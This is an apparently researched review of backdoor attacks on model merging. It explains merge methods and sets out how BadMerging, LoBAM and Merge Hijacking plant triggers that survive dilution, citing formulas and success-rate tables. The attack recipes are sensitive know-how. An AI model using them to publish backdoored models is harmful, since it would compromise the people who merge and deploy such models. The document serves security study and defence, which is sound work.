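# Backdoor attacks on merged large language models through one malicious fine-tuned model

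## How model merging works and how a backdoor enters through it

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. For large language models, the networks being merged are usually fine-tuned models, which are copies of one pre-trained model, the base model, that different people have trained further on their own data, such as mathematics problems or medical questions. The fine-tuned models that go into a merge are called its constituents. The merged model picks up some of the skill of each constituent, and making it requires no further training and no access to the constituents' training data.

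The fine-tuned models used in a merge often come from strangers. Anyone can upload one to a public platform such as Hugging Face, and whoever merges it copies the uploader's changes into the weights of their own model. An attacker can therefore publish a fine-tuned model that contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, and wait for somebody to merge it. Since 2024, researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether the backdoor survives merging. If it does, one malicious model among several could determine what the merged model writes when that signal is present.

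### Merging as addition

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the notation that most later work uses. Write $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for the weights of the base model and $\theta_i$ for the weights of constituent number $i$. The task vector of that constituent is the difference between the two:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

It has one entry for every weight in the model, and the entry records how far fine-tuning moved that weight and in which direction. To merge, one multiplies each task vector by a number, the merge coefficient $c_i$, and adds the results to the base model:

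$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i c_i\,\tau_i$$

With one constituent and a coefficient of 1, the formula returns that constituent unchanged. When the coefficients add to 1, the merged model is a weighted average of its $n$ constituents, or their plain average if each coefficient is $1/n$. Ilharco and colleagues applied one coefficient to the whole sum and chose its value by testing on held-out data. Later researchers have found benefits in tuning a separate coefficient for each task, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

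The constituents need the same architecture and, in practice, the same base model. Models that start from the same pre-trained weights share the early part of their training path, so their weights can still be combined after fine-tuning. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with earlier work on networks that share no training history, where naive blending can make accuracy collapse. Many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which learns only a small change to the weights. For Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, LoRA trains about 60 million numbers, according to *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack that trains the malicious model against simulated merges. A LoRA change converts into a full-size task vector without loss, so the same formula applies.

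Several task vectors can often be added together without much interference. The usual explanation is that task vectors for different tasks lie almost at right angles to one another, so adding one leaves the others mostly undisturbed. Ilharco and colleagues measured this on image models and found the largest exceptions among similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition. Merging pairs of task vectors kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate models, and merging all eight kept 91.2%. The explanation has limits because a neural network does not respond linearly to changes in its weights, so a sum of changes can have effects that none of them had alone.

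Merging takes little compute, but the merged model usually does each task worse than the model fine-tuned for that task. Yadav and colleagues compared methods on T5-large, an older language model from Google. The separate fine-tuned models averaged 88.8 points on the test tasks, and a single model trained on all the tasks together averaged 88.1. A model made by simply averaging the weights scored 59.6. People accept this kind of loss because joint training requires all the data in one place and a compute-intensive training run. Much of the research on merge methods aims to reduce the loss.

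### Six merge methods

Six methods recur in the experiments on backdoors. They differ mainly in what they do to the task vectors before adding them.

Task Arithmetic, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, adds the unmodified task vectors and multiplies the sum by a single coefficient. Yadav and colleagues give 0.4 as the recommended value when there is no validation data for tuning. With that coefficient, Task Arithmetic scored 73.5 on the T5-large comparison.

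TIES, from Yadav and colleagues, is meant to reduce interference between constituents. It keeps only the largest entries of each task vector by magnitude (the top 20% in the standard recipe) and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it adds up the surviving entries, takes the sign of the total, and averages only the entries with that sign, leaving zeros out of the count. If a weight's surviving entries are +0.6, +0.2 and −0.2, a plain average gives +0.2, while TIES drops the negative entry and gives +0.4.

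DARE sets a random share of each task vector's entries to zero and enlarges the remaining ones to compensate. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the first attack on merged language models, used a drop rate of 0.2, which enlarges the remaining entries by a quarter. DELLA builds on DARE but ranks the entries in each row of a weight matrix by size and is more likely to drop the small ones.

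Model Breadcrumbs removes very large weight changes as outliers and very small ones as noise, then adds up the rest as Task Arithmetic does. AIM scales each weight's change using information about the model's activations, the values that pass between its layers as it runs.

The open-source toolkit MergeKit, which Zhang and colleagues used for their experiments, offers all six. People can therefore merge models without a research background or a training cluster.

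### How common merging is

The most recent figure, from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, is over 160 merged derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used open model from Alibaba. The total across all base models must be much larger. The count does not show how many of these merges include models from strangers or how many people use the merged models.

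Zhang and colleagues make the broader claims that merged models consistently top the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and that merging is now offered as a commercial-style service. For the leaderboard claim, they cite a paper that describes a Japanese mathematics model built from community models on Hugging Face. That model is a good example of merging, but it is weak evidence of how widespread the practice is.

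How people choose constituent models matters as much for security as the number of merges. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues found 427 models on Hugging Face that were compatible with their own fine-tuned T5 models. They tried adding each candidate's task vector and kept whichever did best on held-out data, which raised the average score on four text tasks from 78.1 to 78.6. The experiment did not involve attacks, but this kind of selection rule admits any model that raises the score, regardless of who made it or what else it does.

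### The backdoor and the attacker

The trigger is the signal that activates a backdoor. It can be a rare word, a whole sentence or a grammatical pattern. The payload is what the model does in response, such as writing a fixed text, refusing a harmless request or complying with a harmful one. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so an ordinary test of its abilities will not reveal the backdoor.

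Most attackers in this literature plant backdoors by poisoning training data. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a function that turns a training pair $(x, y)$ into $(x', y')$, where $x'$ is the input with the trigger added and $y'$ is the output the attacker wants. The attacker applies the function to part of the data and then fine-tunes the model as usual. The model learns the task from the clean examples, and from the poisoned ones it learns to produce $y'$ when the trigger appears.

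Researchers judge the result by two measures. The first is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack inputs on which the model produces the payload. It should be compared with a baseline, the rate for a clean model, because a clean model sometimes produces the payload by accident. Arora and colleagues used the label "negative" as the payload in a test on film reviews, and a clean model gave that label to between 3.8% and 41.4% of the positive reviews with a trigger, depending on the kind of trigger. The baseline is zero when the payload is a fixed string that no clean model would write.

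Utility is how well a model does its ordinary tasks on inputs without an attack. An attacked merge is fairly compared with a clean merge, which is the same merge with no malicious constituent, because merging itself lowers utility somewhat. Yuan and colleagues' clean merge of three Llama-3-8B models scored 84.6% on a task of matching questions to answers, 5.2 points below the constituent that specialised in it. An attacked merge that also scored 84.6% would show no visible harm from the attack on this task.

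Yuan et al. and Zhang et al. assume nearly the same attacker. The attacker knows the base model, including its weights, because the models that people merge are open. They have training data for some ordinary task and control every step of fine-tuning one model, the malicious constituent. They do not know which other constituents, how many of them, or what merge method and coefficients the victim will choose, and they cannot adjust anything after publishing their model.

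The attacker also has to get a victim to use the malicious model. If that model did its advertised task badly, it would fail the checks that people run before merging. Yuan and colleagues therefore require the malicious model to match a clean model on its advertised task, and the merged model that includes it to match the clean merge on every task. The second condition matters because a victim who sees the merged model fail at mathematics, for example, will swap out constituent models until the fault disappears.

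These assumptions are modest and require no special access. Both papers base their case on the openness of the platforms rather than on a real incident, and the researchers made the merges they attacked in their experiments. Yuan and colleagues came closest to real practice by merging their malicious model with models that other people had published, including a mathematics model from Nvidia. Arora and colleagues also cite a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security hid a tampered language model on Hugging Face. The demonstration showed how easily a bad model can get onto the platform, but it did not involve a merge.

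### How merging dilutes a planted change

Suppose that the malicious constituent's task vector has two parts, an honest part that does the advertised task and a planted change $b$ that carries the backdoor:

$$\tau_{\text{atk}} = \tau_{\text{honest}} + b$$

Splitting the task vector this way makes the effect of merging easy to see, although training does not separate the two parts so neatly. The merge multiplies the whole vector by its coefficient, so the merged model receives $c_{\text{atk}}\,b$ instead of the full planted change $b$. The planted change keeps one third of its size in an equal merge of three models, 30% at a coefficient of 0.3, and 40% at the 0.4 that Yadav and colleagues give for Task Arithmetic.

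The merging method determines how much of the planted change remains as more models are added. A plain average shrinks the planted change with each added model, leaving one half with two models and one sixth with six. Task Arithmetic with a fixed coefficient keeps 40% of the planted change whether there are three other models or seven, although the other models' changes accumulate around it. TIES drops a planted entry if it is too small to make the top 20% or if its sign loses the vote. An entry that passes both tests enters the merge at full size if no other model has a surviving entry at that weight and the overall coefficient is 1, because TIES leaves the other models' zeros out of the average.

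The benign constituents contribute their own term, the sum of $c_j\,\tau_j$ over all of them. This term directly cancels very little of the planted change. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of −0.01 between the two for backdoors, where 0 means a right angle and −1 means exact opposition. The benign term can still damage the backdoor by moving the model to a place in weight space where the attacker never tested it.

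The ASR does not shrink in proportion to the planted change. At one third of its original size, the change may still tip the model's choice every time, or it may never do so. The attack is harder in text generation than in classification because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and feeds each back in as input, so it has to get every token of the payload right. If a merged model got each token of a 20-token payload right with a probability of 95%, it would complete the whole text only about 36% of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite this compounding of small errors as a main reason why methods that work on classifiers fail on language models.

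An attacker could compensate for an equal merge of three models by making the malicious change three times as large. But the published model carries that change at full strength, and a larger change disturbs its performance on ordinary tasks more, which a careful victim checks. The backdoor therefore has to work after the merge dilutes it, without spoiling the published model.

### Merging as an accidental cure

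Merging can undo a backdoor if the attacker ignores dilution. In 2024, Arora and colleagues proposed using this as a defence, by averaging the weights of a model that may contain a backdoor with those of other models for the same task. They tested five known backdoor attacks, mostly on BERT, a small language model used here as a text classifier. The table shows the ASR on film reviews from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, before and after averaging. The merge of six combined one clean model with five models that each had a different backdoor.

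| Attack and its trigger | Backdoored model alone | Average with one clean model | Average of all six | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet: rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent: an extra sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic: a sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| LWS: swapped synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| BITE: words typical of one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

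Merging six models brought most attack success rates close to those of a clean model without reducing accuracy on ordinary reviews. Across four datasets, attack success fell by about 75% on average. It also helped that the backdoors differed, so each was present in only one of the six models. The result may not apply to a merge of several models with the same backdoor.

How much of the backdoor survives depends heavily on which clean models are merged with the backdoored one. Arora and colleagues averaged the BadNet model with a single clean model trained on another review dataset, which again halved the planted change. The ASR was 99.5% when the clean model was trained on IMDB film reviews and 78.0% when it was trained on Amazon product reviews. The table's merge with a clean SST-2 model also used a coefficient of one half, but its ASR was 59.3%, so the amount of dilution alone cannot predict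 the outcome. Merging the BadNet model with the IMDB model, the Amazon model and a third trained on Yelp reviews lowered the ASR to 13.1%. A backdoored model also kept more of its backdoor when it had trained for longer than the clean model it was merged with.

TIES removed backdoors about as well as plain averaging when all the merged models were trained on the same dataset, but less well when they were trained on different ones. Arora and colleagues do not explain the difference. A possible reason is that models trained on different datasets may change different weights, and averaging in TIES does not shrink a malicious change to a weight that no other model changed.

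In most of these tests, models chose between a few labels, but Arora and colleagues also tested models that write text. They took backdoored language models from a public competition on detecting such attacks, in which the payload was a particular string. Averaging them with a single clean model lowered the ASR from 98.5% to 2.0%, which fits the point that a text payload is easier to break than a label.

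Yuan and colleagues later saw the same effect on newer models while developing an attack meant to survive merging. As a baseline, they used data poisoning to plant an ordinary backdoor in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, then merged each with two clean models. The ASR fell from 100% before the merge to 0% after it with Task Arithmetic, Model Breadcrumbs, DARE and DELLA. Merging therefore works well as an accidental defense against backdoors with fixed-text payloads when the attacker doesn't plan for merging.

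Attackers who prepare for the merge can create backdoors that survive it. Merge Hijacking and RogueMerge both did this in language models, and researchers had earlier built BadMerging and LoBAM to carry backdoors through merges of image classifiers.

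## The first attacks on merged models, built for image classifiers

The first backdoors designed to survive merging appeared in 2024, in two papers on image classifiers. In *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), the attacker fully fine-tunes one malicious model that goes into the merge. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the attack for attackers who only have enough computing power to fine-tune with LoRA.

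### The classifiers and the merges

Both attacks target CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures to text, and models like it. CLIP has two encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers, its embedding. The visual encoder $V_\theta$ embeds the image, and the text encoder $T$ embeds the name of each possible label, such as "stop sign". The score of label $k$ for an image $x$ is the inner product of the two embeddings, and the model picks the label with the highest score:

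$$s_k(x;\theta)=\langle V_\theta(x),\,T(k)\rangle$$

People who fine-tune CLIP usually leave the text encoder unchanged, so all the models being merged share the same label embeddings, and merging changes only the visual encoder. This helps the attacker, who can compute the embedding of the words "stop sign" before the merge. To make the merged model classify an image as a stop sign, the trigger has to move the image's embedding close to that of the words.

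Zhang, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models of three sizes on thirteen datasets. Their standard merge combined one malicious model, trained on CIFAR100 or ImageNet100 (photo collections with 100 labels each), with five benign models trained to classify car models, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. They merged these with Task Arithmetic, TIES and three methods that use data. RegMean derives its coefficients from the constituents' activations, AdaMerging learns a separate coefficient for each layer of each constituent, and Surgery adds a small correction module to an AdaMerging merge. They used a sixth method, plain averaging, only to merge models that all do the same task. The trigger was a patch covering 1% to 1.5% of the image, and the payload was a label of the attacker's choice.

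In an on-task attack, the attacker's target label belongs to the malicious model's own task, so a malicious CIFAR100 model might make the merged model label every CIFAR100 image containing the trigger "aquarium fish". In an off-task attack, the target label belongs to a task that another model contributes, so the same CIFAR100 model could make the merged model classify a speed-limit sign containing the trigger as a stop sign.

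### A trigger that works at small and large coefficients

Ordinary backdoors failed in these merges. To find out why, Zhang, Chi and colleagues plotted the embeddings of triggered images while lowering the merge coefficient of a backdoored constituent model from 1 to 0. At 1, the embeddings formed a tight cluster that the model classified as the target label. As the coefficient fell, they drifted out of the cluster, and at 0 they were scattered according to what each image showed. Task Arithmetic used a coefficient of 0.3, nearer the scattered end of this range.

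To counter the drift, BadMerging has two stages, one for a coefficient of 0 and one for a coefficient of 1. A triggered image that gets the target label at both values will probably also get it at the values in between.

The first stage deals with a coefficient of 0, where the merged model contains nothing from the attacker. Only the trigger itself can help there, so the attacker optimises its pixels. The benign constituents are unknown, and the base model takes their place. Write $x\oplus t$ for the image $x$ with the patch $t$ pasted in, $y^*$ for the target label, and $\mathcal{L}$ for cross-entropy, a standard training loss that is small when the desired label scores well above the others. The attacker looks for

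$$t^*=\arg\min_t\sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(s(x\oplus t;\theta_{\text{base}}),\,y^*\big)$$

This stage keeps the model's weights fixed and produces an adversarial patch, a pattern that exploits a weakness the network already has. The base model works as a stand-in because the benign task vectors barely interfere (their average cosine similarity was 0.042). When Zhang, Chi and colleagues merged only the five benign models with Task Arithmetic, the patch still caused 96.4% of CIFAR100 images to be classified as the target label.

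The second stage deals with larger coefficients by fine-tuning the malicious constituent. The obvious method would be to train it to give the target label whenever it sees the patch. BadMerging instead mixes the embeddings from the malicious encoder and the clean base encoder:

$$F_p=p\,V_{\theta_{\text{atk}}}(x\oplus t)+(1-p)\,V_{\theta_{\text{base}}}(x\oplus t)$$

The share $p$ changes at random from one training step to the next and stands in for the merge coefficient that the attacker cannot know. Training minimises the sum of an ordinary loss on clean images, which keeps the advertised task accurate, and a weighted backdoor loss on the mixture:

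$$\mathcal{L}\big(s(x;\theta_{\text{atk}}),\,y\big)+w\,\mathcal{L}\big(\langle F_p,T(\cdot)\rangle,\,y^*\big)$$

The backdoor term is the feature-interpolation loss. It helped most on the largest encoder, ViT-L/14, where it kept the attack success rate at around 90%, clearly higher than training on the malicious encoder's output alone.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues attribute the benefit to a curved boundary around the target label's region, which lets some mixtures fall outside even when both ends lie inside. That cannot be the full explanation, because CLIP's label scores are inner products. If $m_k$ is the target label's lead over a rival label $k$, the mixture's lead is $p\,m_k^{\text{atk}}+(1-p)\,m_k^{\text{base}}$, which is positive whenever both leads are. The loss probably helps in two other ways. For images where the patch fails on the base model, it trains the malicious encoder to produce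 a lead large enough to outweigh the deficit. A larger lead also leaves room for error, since a real merge mixes weights and its embeddings only approximately follow the straight line between the two ends.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, derived a limit on that error. If two models share a base model and their weights differ by $\delta$, the gap between the output of the weight mixture and the mixture of the outputs is at most

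$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,H\,\|\delta\|^2$$

where $H$ bounds the curvature of the network's response along the path. The bound is zero at both ends and largest halfway, and it grows with the square of the distance between the models. Mixing embeddings is thus a good substitute for merging as long as fine-tuning has not moved the weights far.

### How well BadMerging worked

The table gives the ASR of on-task attacks when the malicious constituent's task is CIFAR100. It includes four established backdoors for comparison. Zhang, Chi and colleagues also tested each half of their design separately.

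| Attack | Constituent alone | Task Arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Label-Consistent | 89.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| TrojanNN | 100% | 8.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100% | 20.9% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 28.3% | 16.0% |
| Optimised patch only | 0.5% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 42.2% | 23.2% | 11.5% |
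| Feature-interpolation loss only | 100% | 21.8% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| BadMerging, both stages | 100% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 96.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% |

Dynamic Backdoor, the best of the older attacks, also optimises its trigger, but does so during fine-tuning. With ImageNet100 in place of CIFAR100, BadMerging reached an attack success rate of at least 99.8% under all five merging methods.

The row for the optimised patch alone is the most informative baseline. Its CIFAR100 constituent has no backdoor, so this row effectively tests triggered images on a clean merge, and the patch still succeeds on 11.5% to 52.3% of them. The planted backdoor accounts for the remaining 47 to 88 points. The patch almost always fails on a clean CIFAR100 model by itself, which explains why adding one to the five benign constituents cuts the patch's success under Task Arithmetic from 96.4% to 18.2%.

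The attack changed the merged model's accuracy by less than 0.2 points under every merge method, both on-task and off-task. With Task Arithmetic, the clean merge averaged 76.5% over its six tasks and the attacked merge averaged 76.4%. The on-task ASR fell slowly as more models were merged, from 100% with two constituents to 92.5% with eight. Using the largest encoder lowered it by 8 to 10 points. A single malicious constituent could also carry fifteen backdoors, each with its own patch and label, at an average ASR of 96.5%.

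Off-task attacks are harder because the attacker doesn't know the target task's other labels and has only a few images of the target label from its data. Zhang, Chi and colleagues used randomly chosen class names in place of the unknown labels. For the label "Acura RL" in a dataset of car models, the ASR ranged from 89.2% to 96.3% across the merge methods, again with a malicious CIFAR100 model. The ASR exceeded 97% for the labels from the scene, satellite and pet datasets. The researchers attribute the lower figure for cars to the many similar labels in that dataset, whose embeddings lie close together.

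### LoBAM and the weakness of LoRA

BadMerging is much less effective when the attacker trains the malicious model with LoRA. Yin and colleagues reran it on ViT-L/14 in merges of six models. The on-task attack success rate dropped from 98.6% with full fine-tuning to between 46.8% and 58.6% with LoRA, depending on the rank, which sets how many parameters LoRA trains. The off-task rate dropped from 98.3% to between 30.4% and 41.9%.

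They attribute this to LoRA changing the weights too little. The fully fine-tuned malicious model was a Euclidean distance of 129.4 from the base model, measured over all weights, while a medium-rank LoRA version was only 5.3 away. Merging then shrinks this small change further.

LoBAM enlarges the part of the change that carries the backdoor. The attacker trains two models with LoRA, one with the BadMerging objective and one on clean data, and publishes a combination:

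$$\theta_{\text{upload}}=\theta_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{mal}}-\theta_{\text{clean}}),\qquad \lambda>1$$

The expression in brackets is the backdoor vector, $b$. If $\tau_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean model's task vector, the merge receives

$$c_{\text{atk}}\,(\tau_{\text{clean}}+\lambda b)$$

so the factor $\lambda$ makes up for the merge coefficient on the planted part and leaves the ordinary part at its normal size. The method assumes that the subtraction isolates the backdoor, and Yin and colleagues justify this with earlier work on LoRA, in which malicious and ordinary behaviour relied on largely separate layers.

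The enlargement made the attack effective again. Yin and colleagues tested it on three sets of six tasks, drawn from ten datasets. With plain averaging, Task Arithmetic and TIES, LoBAM's ASR was 94.9% to 100% across on-task and off-task attacks, compared with 32.3% to 65.7% for BadMerging with LoRA. BadNets and Dynamic Backdoor stayed below 4%. AdaMerging reduced LoBAM's ASR the most of the four merge methods, to between 71.4% and 89.9%, but the ASR exceeded 98% when the benign models were also fine-tuned with LoRA.

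Yin and colleagues also tried to show that the backdoor vector is the right thing to enlarge. When they instead multiplied the malicious model's weights by $\lambda$, the ASR fell below 1% once $\lambda$ exceeded 2. They conclude that enlarging everything at once does not work. But their test also multiplied the base model's weights, which would damage any network. Enlarging only the malicious task vector would have been a fairer comparison.

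There is less evidence on utility for LoBAM than for BadMerging. Yin and colleagues measure only ASR, so their experiments do not show whether the published model still does its advertised task well or whether the merged model performs as well as a clean one. This matters because the published model carries the enlarged backdoor vector at full strength. Zhu and colleagues later measured ordinary accuracy in six-task merges and found averages of 58.4% with LoBAM and 63.6% with BadMerging, but the comparison lacks a clean merge. It also mixes two kinds of fine-tuning, since they tested LoBAM in a LoRA setting.

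### How later vision research regards the two attacks

BadMerging and LoBAM have become standard test cases for defences on vision models. Zhu and colleagues use BadMerging to represent attackers with the resources for full fine-tuning and LoBAM to represent those without. In off-task attacks under Task Arithmetic, with car models as the target and no defence applied, they measured an ASR of 98.4% for BadMerging and 86.1% for LoBAM. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026) uses BadMerging to test a defence for image-generating diffusion models.

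Researchers have also revised their explanation of why BadMerging works. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of trigger. Injected triggers are fixed patterns that work only because a constituent model learned them, while inherent triggers are optimised by the attacker to exploit weaknesses already in the base model. BadMerging uses an inherent trigger. In their tests, such triggers stayed effective even in merges made entirely of clean models, where injected triggers had no effect. The backdoor vectors of BadMerging models were also more similar to one another (cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72) than those of BadNets models (0.39 to 0.47), which fits the idea that BadMerging attacks exploit a common weakness.

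The figures from Zhu and colleagues support this reading. Before merging, the BadMerging trigger produced the target label for 79.3% of images on their separately fine-tuned car model, which the attacker had not touched. Merging raised the rate to 98.4%. For LoBAM, it rose from 54.3% to 86.1%. Much of the attacks' success in these tests therefore comes from the trigger patch, and a victim who excluded the malicious model would still be exposed to the patch.

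BadMerging has also done worse in one replication. Pawlak and colleagues merged one malicious model with nine clean ones trained for the same task, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The ASR averaged 27.3% on CIFAR100 and 84.0% on ImageNet100, with large variation between runs, whereas Zhang, Chi and colleagues had reported more than 90% in merges of this kind. This may be because the patch was optimised on a different model. In same-task merges, Zhang, Chi and colleagues optimise it on a clean model that already does the task, while Pawlak and colleagues describe a trigger optimised on the base model. Pawlak and colleagues then combined several backdoor vectors into one, which raised the ASR to 97.2% on CIFAR100 and nearly 100% on ImageNet100. The same step raised the ASR of BadNets, which uses a fixed patch, from under 1% to 12.2% and 29.5% respectively.

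*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) points to the visible patch as a weakness, because defenders can look for it in the input. But both 2024 papers found that the standard detectors they tried failed to flag their models.

### What the designs take from the classifier

Zhang, Chi and colleagues expected their two-stage attack to work for text generation too, but left this for future work. The attacker would create a trigger that makes the base model give a chosen output, then train the malicious constituent on that trigger. Pawlak and colleagues, who also worked with CLIP-like models, list language models as an open question. Both BadMerging and LoBAM depend on features of classifiers that free-text models lack.

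A classifier outputs one label from a fixed set, and the backdoor's payload is one of those labels. On CIFAR100, the target label only has to score higher than 99 others, which a weakened backdoor can still achieve. The classifier also makes only one prediction per image, so small errors cannot compound as they do over a long text.

The label embeddings give the attacker a fixed target because every constituent model keeps the same text encoder. The embedding of "stop sign", for example, is the same before and after the merge. The feature-interpolation loss relies on this because it scores a mixture of two embeddings directly against the labels. In a language model, the internal values at each step depend on the text written so far, and fine-tuning can change every layer between the prompt and the choice of the next token. A long payload therefore has no single embedding for the attacker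 to target.

Finally, pixel values vary continuously, so the attacker can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss, adjust the whole patch a little in the best direction and repeat. This is how the first stage finds a patch that works on a model with no backdoor. Text tokens have no intermediate values, so the attacker has to search among whole tokens or choose a trigger word in advance.

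## Merge Hijacking: a fixed word planted in language models tuned for classification

Merge Hijacking uses a trigger word that the attacker picks in advance and works entirely by changing the weights. Yuan and colleagues presented it in July 2025 at ACL, a major computational linguistics conference. Like LoBAM, Merge Hijacking enlarges a backdoor vector before the merge dilutes it.

Yuan and colleagues extend that design by deriving the vector from several tasks at once, so that the trigger also works on tasks the attacker has never seen. They finish by fine-tuning the model so that the published version still performs well at its advertised task.

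### The four steps

The attacker gathers several small public datasets and fine-tunes the base model on them twice, once with only clean examples and once with some poisoned ones. As in LoBAM, subtracting the clean model from the poisoned one gives the backdoor vector $b$. One dataset could produce such a vector, but the response to the trigger might then depend on the wording of that task. Yuan and colleagues used four datasets, covering the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), grammatical correctness (CoLA), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and spam in text messages.

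In the second step, the attacker thins the vector at random. Rank its entries by absolute size, and write $r_j$ for the rank of entry $j$ on a scale from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. The entry survives with probability

$$p_j=\delta-\epsilon+2\epsilon\,r_j$$

where $\delta$ is the average share of entries that survive and $\epsilon$ sets how strongly the rule favours large ones. The attacker divides each surviving entry by its probability and sets the rest to zero:

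$$b'_j=\begin{cases} b_j/p_j & \text{with probability } p_j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Yuan and colleagues intend this thinning to remove redundant changes that would disturb the merge, but on average it leaves the vector unchanged, because the expected value of $b'_j$ is $p_j\cdot b_j/p_j=b_j$. Small entries are less likely to survive than large ones, but those that do are scaled up by a larger factor. DELLA, one of the merge methods a victim might choose, treats task vectors in much the same way.

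The third step enlarges the thinned vector by a factor $\lambda$ and adds it to the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{mal}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,b'$$

The result has a strong backdoor but no particular skill. In the fourth step, the attacker therefore fine-tunes it on the advertised task, again with a share of poisoned examples, by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}$ over the poisoned dataset $D^*$:

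$$\theta_{\text{atk}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D^*}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big),\qquad\text{starting from }\theta=\theta_{\text{mal}}$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$. Yuan and colleagues call this mask fine-tuning and intend it to leave the backdoor vector intact, but their objective contains no mask. Only the poisoned examples make the training less likely to erase the backdoor.

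If $u$ is the change that the fourth step makes, the malicious constituent's task vector is $\lambda b'+u$, and the merge receives

$$c_{\text{atk}}\,(\lambda\,b'+u)$$

Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2 in most experiments. An equal merge of three models then contains two thirds of the thinned vector, instead of the one third it would contain without the enlargement. LoBAM enlarges its vector in the same way but has no counterpart to the fourth step, which repairs the published model afterwards.

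### Three classification tasks in one merged model

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. For each base model, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned three constituents with LoRA on 500 examples each. The malicious one was presented as a model for MRPC, the sentence-comparison task. One benign model was tuned for QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the other for detecting hate speech in tweets. The trigger was the rare word "MG", placed at a random position in the prompt, and the payload was the word "merging". They measured ASR and utility on 500 test examples per task, so one percentage point equals five examples.

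The table gives the ASR after merging as a range over the three tasks.

| Merge method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 91.8–92.6% | 89.2–90.2% | 89.2–90.2% |
| DARE | 94.0–94.6% | 95.8–96.4% | 93.2–93.6% |
| DELLA | 95.4–96.8% | 94.2–95.8% | 94.0–94.4% |

Within each merge, the attack success rate (ASR) differs by less than two points between tasks. The trigger works about as well on questions and tweets, which only the benign models were fine-tuned to classify, as on the attacker's own task. Ordinary data poisoning failed in the same merges.

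Task Arithmetic keeps every entry of the attacker's vector, while the other three methods remove some, which probably explains their lower figures. Breadcrumbs has the strongest effect, perhaps because it discards the very large changes that the attack depends on. The experiments did not include TIES, which would remove far more of a planted vector than DARE does at the drop rate used here.

Some of the reported numbers may be unreliable. The Breadcrumbs figures for Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B are identical to the decimal on all three tasks, which could be a copying error. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues merged two malicious models with different triggers, one of which was meant to produce a refusal. The success rates they report for this experiment are identical to the utility scores from one of their defence tests.

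The attacked merge's utility stayed close to the clean merge's. The scores under Task Arithmetic are below, with the clean merge first and the attacked merge second.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (the attacker's task) | 77.8% → 74.4% | 79.2% → 78.4% | 77.6% → 75.2% |
| QNLI | 84.6% → 84.6% | 86.8% → 87.2% | 80.0% → 82.4% |
| Hate speech | 85.8% → 84.8% | 86.2% → 85.4% | 93.0% → 92.0% |

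The drop of 3.4 points on MRPC with Llama-3-8B is the largest under any of the four merge methods. On the other two tasks, the attack never lowered scores by more than 2.4 points. A victim without a clean merge for comparison could hardly notice such losses. With 500 examples and one reported figure per setting, several of the losses may also be due to chance.

The published malicious model also performs about as well as a clean one before merging. Yuan and colleagues report how much merging changed each score on MRPC, the model's advertised task, and the pre-merge scores can be calculated from these changes. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, the malicious and clean models both scored 80.8%. With the other two base models, their scores differed by about half a point.

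### Dilution, triggers and missing steps

Most of the further experiments used Llama-3-8B with Task Arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues first varied the number of merged tasks from two to six and measured an ASR of 100% throughout. Utility fell as they added tasks, but equally so in the clean merge. They then varied the malicious model's merge coefficient, splitting the remainder equally between the other two models. At low coefficients, the backdoor mostly failed and the merged model's performance on MRPC approached guessing. A coefficient of 0.2 was enough for a high ASR. Above one third, utility on the two benign tasks declined.

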